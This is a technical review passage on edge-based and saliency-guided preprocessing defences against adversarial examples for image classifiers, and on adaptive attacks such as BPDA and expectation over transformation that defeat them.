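Smoothing, rounding and compression mostly apply one rule to the whole image. Feature enhancement keeps or strengthens chosen structure, usually edges, and suppresses the rest. An edge is a place where brightness changes sharply, such as the outline of a shoe. People recognise objects mainly by their outlines, while image classifiers also rely on fine texture that people hardly notice. Changes to texture should not affect a classifier that receives only strong edges, which would leave an attacker fewer useful pixels.

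Smith (2019), in *A Useful Taxonomy for Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, describes the extreme case, a classifier that trains and runs on binary edge images, where each pixel is either edge or background. Smith argues that it would be highly robust because edge detection removes every invisible perturbation, although large visible changes could still fool it. This thought experiment assumes that invisible changes never alter the edges. However, an edge detector needs a threshold to separate weak edges from strong ones, and a very small change can push a pixel across it.

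### Selective filtering in SSCNets

Tariq, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *SSCNets*, put an edge-selecting layer in front of a classifier and tested it against JSMA, among other attacks. The defence has four steps:

1. A high-pass or Sobel filter computes the edge strength e of every pixel. A high-pass filter compares a pixel with its neighbours, and a Sobel filter compares the pixels on one side of it with those on the other.
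2. A steep sigmoid function turns the edge strength into a mask S, which is close to 0 for weak edges and close to 1 for strong ones. The switch happens at a threshold t of about 0.11.
3. The layer multiplies the image by the mask. Pixels near strong edges keep their colour, and flat regions turn almost black.
4. The classifier trains again with the layer in place, because masked images look very different from ordinary ones.

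With X for the image, the classifier's new input is

I = X · S(X), where S = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(e − t)))

The constant k sets how steep the switch is. In the first version of the paper, k was 5 and training adjusted the threshold together with the network's weights. A higher threshold removes more weak edges, including some an attacker has added, but also more of the detail the classifier needs.

### What the mask does to the saliency map

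Every step of the layer has a derivative, so a white-box attacker can compute a saliency map for the whole system. Differentiating the masked image gives two terms:

∂Iᵢ/∂xⱼ = Sᵢ · [i = j] + xᵢ · k · Sᵢ(1 − Sᵢ) · ∂eᵢ/∂xⱼ

The bracket is 1 if i and j are the same pixel and 0 otherwise. This term is the effect of changing a pixel while the mask stays fixed, and the other term is the effect of changing the mask.

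In a flat region, S is close to 0 and both terms are nearly zero. At a strong edge, S is close to 1, so small changes no longer affect the mask and the pixel keeps its ordinary derivative. Near the threshold, small changes affect the mask strongly. The table shows this for a pixel of brightness 0.5 that is slightly brighter than its neighbours, using a high-pass filter and an illustrative k of 100.

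| Edge strength | Mask | Derivative of the pixel's masked value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| 0.11 | 0.5 | 13 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 1 |

The saliency map is therefore weak in flat regions and concentrated near edges. Its highest values tend to lie on edges of medium strength, where the mask can make the system more sensitive than the unprotected classifier. For example, if a pixel's neighbours average 0.4, raising the pixel from 0.50 to 0.52 raises its masked value from 0.13 to 0.38, a change about twelve times as large.

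### A pixel that makes its own edge

A large change in a flat region can still have an effect even though the derivative there is small. Suppose an attacker turns one pixel fully white in a uniform grey area of brightness 0.5. The high-pass filter gives this pixel an edge strength of 0.5, far above the threshold, so the mask lets the pixel through. The classifier's input at this pixel jumps from almost 0 to 1, twice the change that would occur without the defence. The derivative at the original image predicts a change of less than 0.001.

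A Sobel filter behaves differently because it gives the central pixel no weight. A lone white pixel on a black background has an edge strength of zero, so the mask removes it. Its neighbours have high edge strengths, but they are black and stay black when multiplied by the mask. Two white pixels side by side pass through the mask because each gives the other an edge. On a grey background, even a lone white pixel makes the grey pixels around it visible to the classifier.

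These points are inferred from the formula; Tariq and colleagues do not report them. They suggest that the layer partly masks gradients. An attacker who follows derivatives will look near existing edges, while a search that tries large changes directly could also use flat regions. In the paper's example images, the perturbations for the defended network lie mostly along edges. Tariq and colleagues take this to mean that the attacker has fewer options, but it may also be because the derivatives lead the attack there.

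### Results by attacker

The results depended on the attack and on what the attacker knew. Edge filters without the threshold did not help against white-box attacks. Selective filtering helped against the fast gradient sign method but not against JSMA. Both kinds of filter weakened attacks computed on an undefended network and then transferred to a defended one. Some of that protection may come from retraining rather than the filter.

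On CIFAR-10, the selective layer raised the accuracy of VGG-16, a standard deep network, from 16% to 30% under white-box attack. The attack was apparently the fast gradient sign method. Accuracy on clean images fell from 93.7% to 89.9%. The first version of the paper used a smaller network, whose accuracy under the same attack rose from 8.87% to 34.34%. A rival defence, which limits how strongly the network's neurons can respond, reached 35%, and feature squeezing reached 21%.

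JSMA still succeeded, but its changes became more visible on colour images. On MNIST, the size of the perturbations hardly depended on the filter, perhaps because digits already consist of strong edges. Tariq and colleagues count greater visibility as a success for the defence, since a person might notice the attack. However, JSMA's larger perturbations do not show that smaller ones would have failed, because the defence may have led JSMA to choose worse pixels, as with defensive distillation.

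Tariq and colleagues argue that JSMA succeeds because it is iterative, unlike the fast gradient sign method. Recomputing the derivatives probably helps, because a changed pixel can create an edge that the next step uses. But the attacks also differ in how far they can change a pixel. Small changes often leave edge strengths below the threshold, whereas JSMA can turn a pixel fully white and open the mask at once. Testing projected gradient descent would help separate these explanations, because it is iterative but makes only small changes.

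In the first version, the filtered CIFAR-10 network resisted Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack well even though the attack is iterative, which counts against the idea that iteration alone is enough to defeat the filter. The filter did worse on MNIST. The paper attributes this to the attack adding edges strong enough to pass the mask, which has more to do with the size of the changes than with iteration. The evidence is thin because these tests started from ten images and ran the attack for only 100 iterations.

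A later version of the paper added the Boundary Attack, which uses no derivatives. On ten CIFAR-10 images, it found adversarial examples at an average L2 distance of 789 with the layer and 178 without it. This is the best evidence that the layer does more than hide derivatives, at least for L2 changes. However, the attack stopped after 25,000 classifications per image, and stopping early overestimates the distance. The sharp jumps in the mask may also have slowed the attack's progress, so the true ratio between the two distances could be lower than the measured 4.4.

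### Attacks through the edge detector

Other defences discard the photograph and classify only its edge map. Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Can Shape Structure Features Improve Model Robustness under Diverse Adversarial Settings?*, trained classifiers on edge maps and attacked the whole system, including the edge detector. They compared three detectors:

- RCF is a neural network trained to draw edges.
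- Canny is a classical method. It blurs the image, computes brightness gradients with Sobel filters and thins the edges to single lines. It then keeps strong edges, along with weak ones connected to them.
- Robust Canny, their own version, also sets all gradients below a chosen level to zero before the thinning step.

Canny edge detection either keeps or discards each pixel, a step with no useful derivative, so Sun and colleagues used a differentiable approximation of Canny to guide the attack. The table gives percentage accuracy on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, with an L-infinity attack budget of 25/255.

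| Attack | RCF | Canny | Robust Canny |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.15 | 88.32 | 87.00 |
| Fast gradient sign | 50.07 | 66.98 | 79.03 |
| Projected gradient descent, 10 steps | 3.37 | 54.07 | 78.53 |
| Projected gradient descent, 40 steps | 0.18 | 39.99 | 76.75 |

An edge map alone therefore does not protect a classifier. The attack fooled the neural edge detector almost as easily as it would fool a classifier. Accuracy with plain Canny fell as the attack took more steps, and might have fallen further with additional steps. Accuracy with Robust Canny changed little between 10 and 40 steps, which is more encouraging, although a poor approximation of its derivatives could also produce this pattern.

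Sun and colleagues argue that an attacker with a small budget per pixel can hardly make an edge appear or disappear. This reasoning does not carry over to sparse attacks. If a Sobel filter is applied to a flat area after a light 3 × 3 blur, an attacker who may change every pixel by 25/255 can create a gradient of about 0.6 at most. An attacker who changes one pixel from black to white creates a gradient of 0.75. A cutoff between these values would block the dense attack but let the single-pixel change through. A wider blur would weaken that change further, but it would also blur real edges.

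### Edge defences that the attack bypassed

Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, added each photograph's Canny edge map as an extra input channel. The network was trained on adversarial examples, and the system recomputed the edge map from the possibly attacked photograph before classifying it. On CIFAR-10, under 40 steps of projected gradient descent with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the system's accuracy was 66.1%, compared with 45.0% for an adversarially trained network without edges.

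The comparison favours the edge defence because the attack did not account for the Canny edge detector. The attack perturbed the edge map as if it were another input channel, and the defence then replaced that channel with a newly computed edge map. Without this replacement, the same network was only 15.5% accurate, so much of the reported robustness comes from discarding part of the perturbation.

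Borji also ran two adaptive tests, both transfer attacks that used a stand-in for Canny. One stand-in was an existing neural edge detector, and the other was a network trained to imitate Canny on MNIST. Both attacks fooled the classifier behind the stand-in, but the resulting images mostly failed against the classifier behind the real Canny.

The defence also appeared to withstand the Boundary Attack. That attack keeps only images that the attacked model misclassifies, so the attacked model can't have been the complete defence with recomputed edges. Borji left sparse attacks and attacks on edge pixels to future work.

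Kansana, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Edge-Based Learning for Improved Classification Under Adversarial Noise*, trained six networks on Canny edge maps of brain scans and chest X-rays. Under the fast gradient sign method, VGG-16's accuracy on brain scans fell from 85% to 22% with ordinary images, but only from 77% to 73% with edge maps. ResNet-50's accuracy under attack was about the same with ordinary images (67%) as with edge maps (66%).

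These tests seem to have added the noise directly to the edge map, after edge detection. A real attacker would alter the scan, and the edge detector could then magnify the change. The paper's own pictures suggest this, because noise that is almost invisible in a brain scan becomes clearly visible after Canny edge detection. This contradicts the hypothesis that edges stay stable.

Edge maps can also control how strongly a filter blurs each part of a photograph. *Context-Aware Image Denoising with Auto-Threshold Canny Edge Detection to Suppress Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Jalalpour and Feng, 2021) uses Canny edge detection to blur less near edges, then reduces the image to 128 colours. The attacks targeted the classifier alone and did not account for the edge detector or the blur. The table shows Inception v3's accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs.

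| Treatment | DeepFool | Iterated fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 0.85% |
| Uniform blur | 88.3% | 76.45% |
| Uniform blur and fewer colours | 91.5% | 87% |
| Canny-guided blur and fewer colours | 94.1% | 88.45% |

Uniform blurring accounts for most of the recovery. Canny guidance adds 2.6 percentage points against DeepFool and 1.45 against the iterated attack. Wang and colleagues chose the edge detector's main setting based on classification accuracy under these attacks, so part of this small gain may come from tuning. Their comparison also leaves out clean images, where keeping the edges sharp should help most.

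### The cost of discarding detail

Edge-based defences lose little clean accuracy when outlines are enough to identify the class, and a lot when they are not.

| Defence | Dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary input | Clean accuracy, edge-based input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSCNets, small network | MNIST | 99.22% | 97.64% |
| SSCNets, small network | CIFAR-10 | 62.43% | 57.14% |
| SSCNets, VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 93.7% | 89.9% |
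| Borji, edge map alone | MNIST | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Borji, edge map alone | CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 49.0% |

SSCNets loses less accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the edge map alone because its mask keeps the colours near each edge. Borji's network, which took both the photograph and its edge map as input, reached 86.0% accuracy before any adversarial training. But including the photograph also let the attacker manipulate texture again. Under projected gradient descent at 8/255, the network's accuracy was 1.9%, or 30.6% when the edges were recomputed.

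Sun and colleagues tried to restore the missing detail instead. They used a second network to turn each edge map into a full image, which they then gave to the classifier. This improved clean accuracy on datasets with clear outlines, such as clothing and faces, but hardly at all on datasets with cluttered scenes.

*Harnessing Edge Information for Improved Robustness in Vision Transformers* adds edge information to an existing classifier without changing its weights. A small extra network processes the edges and feeds the result into the classifier's middle layers. The paper reports better robustness with no loss of clean accuracy. The classifier still receives the whole photograph, so an attacker can still manipulate its texture.

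Training can also make a network prefer edges without an edge detector at the input. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, did this with an event camera, which records only changes in brightness and so mainly picks up contours. A network trained on event-camera recordings of ImageNet photographs served as the teacher. A ResNet-34 then learned from the ordinary photographs, using both their labels and the teacher's predictions.

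This student relied more on shape than an ordinary ResNet-34 and was less affected by the loss of colour. Its clean accuracy was 69.7%, compared with 73.9% for the ResNet-34 and 53.5% for a student that learned only from the teacher's predictions. The student had no separate edge detector to bypass, so projected gradient descent attacked the whole network. Under this attack, it was more accurate than the ordinary network at budgets up to 1/255. Kihara and colleagues tested neither larger budgets nor AutoAttack, so the experiment is evidence of a gain only against very small changes.

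The student kept more of its accuracy than the ordinary network under heavy JPEG compression, which removes texture, but less under heavy pixelation, which breaks up edges. It also lost more accuracy than the ordinary network when the image was cut into tiles and shuffled. An attacker may therefore need to target different structure, not simply make a larger change. *ShapePuri* (2026), a later shape-based defence, guides the cleaning of attacked images with signed distance functions, which describe a shape by the distance of each point from its outline.

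### Using saliency to decide where to clean

A defender can also preserve detail by cleaning the important parts of an image less than the rest. Two defences do this with maps that differ from the saliency maps used in attacks.

*SAD* (Tran, Patrick and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network to predict which parts of a picture stand out to people. The defence divides the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and averages the predicted map over each block, on a scale from 0 to 255. This average sets the block's JPEG quality. If the quality levels are 50, 70 and 90, a background block with an average of 40 gets quality 50, and an object block with an average of 200 gets quality 90.

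Tran and colleagues measured how well other programs could find the salient objects in the cleaned images, not whether cleaning restores the correct label. On 1,000 photographs, the correlation between one program's maps and human-labelled maps was 0.912 before any attack and 0.843 after the fast gradient sign method. Cleaning with SAD raised it to 0.862, while uniform JPEG compression left it at 0.840. DeepFool barely lowered the correlation, to 0.909, and SAD lowered it further, to 0.904. The attacks targeted a classifier, not the programs that drew the maps, so these figures are little evidence of how SAD affects classification or how it would perform against an attacker who knows about it.

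Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, used class activation maps, which show where the network finds evidence for a class. The top class of an attacked image is probably wrong, so they averaged the maps of the five highest-scoring classes, giving each class half the weight of the one before. The defence then works as follows:

1. Pick a random pixel and read its value v from the averaged map, on a scale from 0 to 1.
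2. With probability 1 − v, replace it with another pixel chosen at random from a small window around it.
3. Repeat this 100 times.
4. Remove noise with a wavelet filter, which splits the image into patterns of different sizes and weakens the faint ones.

The tests used ImageNet photographs that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, and the attacker did not know about the defence. The last column gives the results of a majority vote over ten random runs.

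| Attack | No defence | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Fast gradient sign | 20.0% | 79.9% | 81.5% |
| DeepFool | 26.3% | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| JSMA | 25.5% | 91.5% | 97.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | 4.8% | 92.7% | 98.0% |

The defence seems to work especially well against JSMA, but almost any mild disturbance seems to have been enough to counter the attack. Wavelet filtering without any pixel replacements restored accuracy to 89.1%, and JPEG compression alone restored it to 91.6%. Replacing the pixels that JSMA changed can't explain the defence's success, because a hundred replacements affect about one pixel in a thousand and miss nearly all of those changes. The attack had also failed on a quarter of the images before any defence was applied.

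The activation map contributed little to the defence. Prakash and colleagues measured the share of misclassified images that returned to the correct label, first with replacements at random positions and then with the map guiding them. Guidance raised this share from 88.0% to 91.2% for the iterated fast gradient sign method and from 93.1% to 95.2% for Carlini and Wagner's attack. It made no real difference for DeepFool.

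### When the attacker shifts the map

Both defences compute their map from the attacked image and rely on it still marking the right places. In support of this, Prakash and colleagues observed that attacks usually change the top class but leave the other leading classes in place. In 38% of cases, the wrong label was the clean image's second-ranked class, often a close relative such as another kind of elephant. However, these attacks were untargeted, and an attacker who chooses an unrelated target can bring in a class whose map highlights a different part of the image. Because the top class supplies 52% of the weight in the averaged map, this alone could move the protected area.

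An attacker could also attack the saliency map directly. *SAD* would compress a background block at quality 90 instead of 50 if the attacker raised the block's average map value from 40 to 200. Pixel deflection would replace a pixel it had picked with a probability of 10% instead of 90% if the attacker raised the pixel's map value from 0.1 to 0.9. *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) studies attackers with full access to both a classifier and the program that draws its map, and notes that an attacker without this access could train substitutes for both.

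An attacker who changes only a few pixels may not need to move the map, because changes on the object itself fall in the area that the defences clean least. Prakash and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier defence that cropped the image around the object. They argued that pixel deflection avoids the problem because its random choices are not confined to one region. However, the map is designed to make replacements on the object rare.

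Losing the map would harm *SAD* more than pixel deflection, because the map determines the compression of every block in *SAD*, while pixel deflection gained little from its map. Pixel deflection's main weakness was that attacks could take its random replacements into account, as Athalye and Carlini did to defeat it.

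## Attacks that take the preprocessing into account, from 2017

An attacker who knows about a filter g can attack the whole system, F(g(x)), instead of the classifier F alone. According to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks like this rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by early 2020.

### Feature squeezing under an adaptive attack

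In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, Warren He and colleagues retested feature squeezing two months after Xu and colleagues proposed it. They used the same kind of optimiser as Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack. They made the median filter part of the model under attack because it has a derivative. Rounding has a derivative of zero, so they ran the optimiser on the classifier without rounding and checked after every step whether the classifier mislabelled the rounded image. They repeated the search from several random starting points and kept the smallest change that worked.

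The table gives the average L2 change. Every attack succeeded on every image.

| Dataset and defence | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1-bit rounding | 1.38 | 3.86 |
| MNIST, 3 × 3 median | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| MNIST, combined detector | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10, 3-bit rounding | 0.214 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 median | 0.214 | 0.205 |
| CIFAR-10, combined detector | 0.214 | 0.601 |

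The median filters gave no protection. A 5 × 5 filter even made MNIST digits easier to attack, with an average change of 0.612, probably because such a wide filter erases much of a thin stroke.

Rounding increased the change the attack needed almost threefold on MNIST and more than fourfold on CIFAR-10. These figures are upper limits, because the optimiser had no derivatives to guide it through the rounding step. On CIFAR-10, the attack on the combined detector needed a smaller change than the attack on rounding alone. The detector rejects an image if the predictions for the original, rounded and smoothed versions differ too much. An image that passes will usually fool the rounded classifier too, so the search against rounding alone missed closer examples.

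To evade the detector, the attack used gradients from two copies of the classifier, one for the original image and one for the smoothed version. It used the rounded version only in the final check. On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had an average detection score of 0.168, compared with 0.225 for the clean images.

The researchers considered all these changes small, but an L2 change of 3.86 on MNIST is equivalent to turning about 15 black pixels white. Xu and colleagues made the attack harder still by choosing the cutoff between black and white at random. An adaptive attack that used the cutoffs 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together succeeded on 46.5% of images when any wrong label counted as success, and on 28.5% when the target was the least likely class. The average L2 changes were 3.63 and 5.76, and many of the digits became unrecognisable. Rounding therefore probably adds some robustness to L2 attacks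 on MNIST. Neither group ran an adaptive version of the sparse attacks that the median filter was supposed to stop.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* generalised the problem in 2018. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted that year and found that seven depended on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially. They distinguished three causes:

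- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because a step such as rounding has no useful derivative.
- **Stochastic gradients** vary from run to run because the defence makes random choices.
- **Vanishing and exploding gradients** occur when a defence passes an image through a network many times, so that the chain rule multiplies many factors together.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) also lists signs that an attack is too weak to test a defence. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step, and an attack with full access to the model should do at least as well as a transferred one. An attack with no limit on the change should always succeed. If any of these conditions fails, the attack is probably missing adversarial examples that exist. Two other results are suspicious: random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient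 attack found none, or allowing a much larger change does not raise the success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed one of these signs, because a transfer attack reduced accuracy more than a white-box attack, which uses more information. The encoding replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The defenders combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their white-box attack, but adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced accuracy to 67%.

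### Differentiating a stand-in

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no useful derivative. The attacker runs the real preprocessing forwards to get the system's output, but replaces it with a similar, differentiable function when computing derivatives. Many filters leave an image roughly as it was, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. The approximation is then

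∇ₓF(g(x)) ≈ ∇F(z), evaluated at z = g(x)

The attacker filters the image, computes the classifier's derivatives at the filtered image and applies them to the original pixels.

The four-pixel toy classifier shows how this works with rounding. The image (0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4) rounds to (1, 0, 1, 0), which has logits of 2.5 for A and 0 for B. The true derivatives of the rounded system are all zero. With the identity as stand-in, the derivatives of B's lead over A are (−3, 4, 0.5, −0.5), so a sparse attacker brightens the second pixel, here in steps of 0.1:

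| Second pixel | After rounding | Logit of A | Logit of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | A |
| 0.3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | A |
| 0.4 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | A |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | B |

The first two steps do not change the pixel's rounded value, but the stand-in's derivatives still give the right direction until the pixel crosses the cutoff. The derivatives are not always right. They also indicate that brightening the third pixel would help, but this has no effect because that pixel already rounds to 1.

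A defence can still withstand BPDA. If the attacker can change each of the four pixels by at most 0.2, the first pixel still rounds to 1 and the second to 0, so B's logit stays at least 2.5 below A's whatever the attacker does. The fast gradient sign method succeeded on the unrounded image under the same limit.

The real filter has to remain in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack was much weaker against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model. BPDA also tends to need more steps than an ordinary attack because each derivative is slightly wrong.

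### Averaging over random choices

Expectation over transformation (EOT) handles random preprocessing. The attacker draws several random versions t₁, …, tₙ of the preprocessing and averages their derivatives:

∇ₓ E[F(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓF(tᵢ(x))

The classifier in the earlier example takes a row of three pixels and depends only on the middle one, with a derivative of 6. Suppose a defence shifts the row one pixel to the left, one to the right or not at all, with equal probability. Each random draw gives a saliency map with a 6 in one position and zeros elsewhere. An attacker who uses a single draw would change one pixel and affect the output in only a third of runs.

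The map averaged over the draws is (2, 2, 2), the same as with a mean filter. Changing all three pixels affects the output in every run. The random shift therefore forces a sparse attacker to change three pixels instead of one to get the same reliability, but it does not protect against an attacker who can change every pixel.

When a preprocessing step is both random and non-differentiable, the attacker can combine the two methods by averaging over random draws and using a differentiable approximation for each draw.

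### Accuracy before and after

The table compares each defence's accuracy in its original tests with its accuracy under an adaptive attack. Athalye and Carlini broke pixel deflection in a separate paper in April 2018. The other results come from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

| Defence | Dataset | Original tests | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformations of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
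| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Pixel deflection, ten runs | ImageNet | 81.5% to 98.0% | 0% |

The original tests of pixel deflection assumed an attacker who didn't know about the defense, so the fall in that row reflects both a stronger attack and a better-informed attacker. The perturbation limit was 4/255 for pixel deflection and about 8/255 for the other defenses, except the transformations, which were tested under an L2 limit.

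Guo and colleagues had recommended transformations that are random and hard to differentiate, but neither property stopped the attacks. EOT alone defeated random cropping, and BPDA with the identity function defeated rounding and JPEG compression. Defeating total variation minimisation and quilting required both methods. Every targeted attack succeeded with the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered.

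Expectation over transformation (EOT) made the system with random resizing give the attacker's chosen label in all ten runs. The paper that introduced random resizing had called an attack over many random choices "computationally impossible".

In the same study, an adversarially trained network without thermometer encoding was 47% accurate under attack, and adding the encoding reduced this to 30%. The network with the encoding had been trained against the defenders' own weaker attack and had not learned to resist stronger ones. PixelDefend also did not improve the robustness of an adversarially trained network.

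Athalye and Carlini attacked pixel deflection by using BPDA to handle the pixel replacements. Their targeted attack succeeded on 97% of images, where success meant that at least nine out of ten random runs gave the target label. They also broke a denoising network, which was differentiable, so ordinary projected gradient descent on the full system was enough. They wrote that "security against oblivious attacks is not useful", since any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place.

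These experiments limited the size of the perturbation in the L2 or L-infinity norm. They show that attackers can obtain usable gradients through nearly any filter, but they do not show how many pixels a saliency-map attack would then have to change.

### A defence with a proof against sparse attacks

Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas (2018), in *Thwarting Adversarial Examples*, designed a defence for L0 attacks. The defence relies on the fact that most of the content of a small image fits into a few wave patterns, which is why JPEG works, while a change to a few isolated pixels spreads over nearly all patterns. If the attacked image is y = x + e, with x made up mostly of k wave patterns and e limited to t pixels, it should be possible to separate x from e.

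Simply keeping the k strongest patterns of y does not work, because one extreme pixel can distort all of them. Bafna and colleagues therefore estimate the image and the attack together, using a method called iterative hard thresholding. Both estimates start at zero, and each round updates them from the previous ones:

1. Subtract the estimated attack from y, convert the result to wave patterns and keep the k strongest as the new estimate of the image.
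2. Subtract the previous estimate of the image from y and keep the t largest pixel differences as the new estimate of the attack.

In an example with k and t both equal to 1, an attacker turns one of four grey pixels of brightness 0.5 white, so that y = (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.5). The strongest pattern is always a uniform grey, and its estimated brightness over successive rounds is 0.625, 0.375, 0.531, 0.469 and 0.508, approaching the correct 0.5. Keeping the strongest pattern without estimating the attack would give 0.625.

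The classifier must also be trained on images that contain only their k strongest patterns. This lowered clean accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on MNIST and less than 2.5 points on Fashion MNIST.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem bounds the error in the recovered patterns for an image with n pixels. If c is the vector of the k strongest patterns in the clean image, c′ the recovered version and r the rest of the clean image, then

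largest error in c′ = O(√(t/n)) · ‖r‖

L2 error in c′ = O(√(kt/n)) · ‖r‖

The O notation omits a constant factor. If the image consists of exactly k patterns, r is zero and the recovery is perfect. The bound holds for every attack on at most t pixels, no matter which pixels the attacker chooses or how much they change.

The proof uses an uncertainty principle. A signal made of k wave patterns must spread over many pixels, because no pixel can hold more than about √(k/n) of the signal's total strength. A sparse attack is concentrated in a few pixels, and the theorem requires t = O(n/k) so that the method can separate the two.

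The theorem applies only if the image is nearly sparse in its wave patterns, which is less true of large photographs, and the defender knows an upper limit on the number of changed pixels. It also covers only the recovered image, not the label the classifier assigns to it. Bafna and colleagues acknowledged that an adversarial example might exist within the remaining error, and that an attacker might aim for it. They thought such an attack would be difficult because they believed the defence was non-differentiable, and they suggested random starting values as a further obstacle.

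The constant hidden in the condition on t also matters. The proof requires 3√(kt/n) to be at most about 0.19, even for the most favourable transformation. With the MNIST settings, n = 784 and k = 40, this gives t ≤ 0.08, which is less than one pixel. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work on larger attacks, but the proof does not cover any of the attacks in the experiments.

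### Results against JSMA and the later break

Bafna and colleagues generated JSMA examples with random targets and several limits on the number of changed pixels. They attacked the classifier without the recovery step. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after recovery.

| Pixels changed | MNIST, attacked | MNIST, recovered | Fashion MNIST, attacked | Fashion MNIST, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
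| 0 | 98.7 | 98.7 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| 15 | 70.6 | 93.5 | 57.3 | 86.1 |
| 30 | 41.0 | 86.1 | 24.8 | 83.1 |
| 55 | 31.1 | 77.7 | 16.5 | 80.2 |

Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack reduced accuracy to zero on both datasets, and recovery raised it to 72.8% on MNIST and 85.7% on Fashion MNIST. The defence had an advantage in this test because it received the exact number of changed pixels for each image.

A variant of the method searches a photograph for a single block of altered pixels. On 700 ImageNet photographs, a printed-looking patch designed to make networks output "toaster" reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.4% to 12.0%. The patch was too large for the ordinary method, but the variant raised accuracy back to 59.7%.

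*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* retested the defence in 2020, along with twelve others from leading conferences, and weakened all thirteen. Its researchers doubted from the start that the defence could be more than 75% accurate on MNIST with 55 changed pixels, since changing about 25 pixels can make people see a different digit.

The recovery method was already differentiable. Converting an image to wave patterns is a linear operation. Keeping the k largest values leaves them unchanged, with a derivative of 1, and sets the others to zero. The derivative is undefined only where two values tie for the last of the k places.

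The researchers therefore rewrote the defence in software that computes derivatives automatically and ran Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack on the whole system without further changes. The median attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with the 15 that Carlini and Wagner had reported for an undefended model. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ, but a more thorough search would also find smaller changes than this form of untargeted attack does. The defence appears to have added no robustness to sparse attacks.

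The L0 attack failed on most images when aimed at the classifier alone, but succeeded when aimed at the classifier and the recovery step together. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees nothing for 15 changed pixels at these settings. Passing an oblivious test is therefore weak evidence that a defence is robust, even when the defence comes with a proof.

### Is random preprocessing harder to attack?

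The sparse Fourier defence, random resizing and pixel deflection all use randomness intended to make attacks harder. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022) that most such defences have too little randomness to resist even ordinary projected gradient descent. An attack with many steps encounters a new random draw at each step, so it partly averages out the randomness even without EOT, which researchers had assumed an attacker would need.

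Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* that random preprocessing should not be expected to make a model more robust. A useful classifier must give a clean image the same label whichever random transformation is applied. The better it does this, the less the transformation affects its output, and the less the transformation can disrupt an adversarial example.

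Randomness also makes tests harder to interpret. A randomised defence may misclassify a clean image in some runs, so an attacker can sometimes succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a randomised classifier that misclassified 5% to 10% of clean inputs. Fixing its random draws did not change its accuracy, but raised the attack's success rate on MNIST from about 90% to 100%.

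### Diffusion purification

Diffusion purification combines randomness with a long chain of computation. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, the best-known defence of this kind, adds enough random noise to the input to mask a small perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model and passes the cleaned image to the classifier.

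An attacker has to differentiate through every denoising step. Storing the intermediate results can take more memory than a graphics processor has, so DiffPure's designers used the adjoint method, which saves memory by approximating the derivatives. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) argues that robustness measured with these approximations may reflect the limits of the test, and provides a way to compute exact derivatives with memory that does not grow with the number of steps.

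BPDA with the identity function works well only when the preprocessing barely changes clean images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared how much various filters change them. Mean filters, Gaussian blur and JPEG leave clean images nearly unchanged, so the identity function approximates these filters well. Diffusion models alter even clean images substantially, so the identity function's derivatives don't match those of the diffusion model. The failure of this attack against a diffusion defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence is robust.

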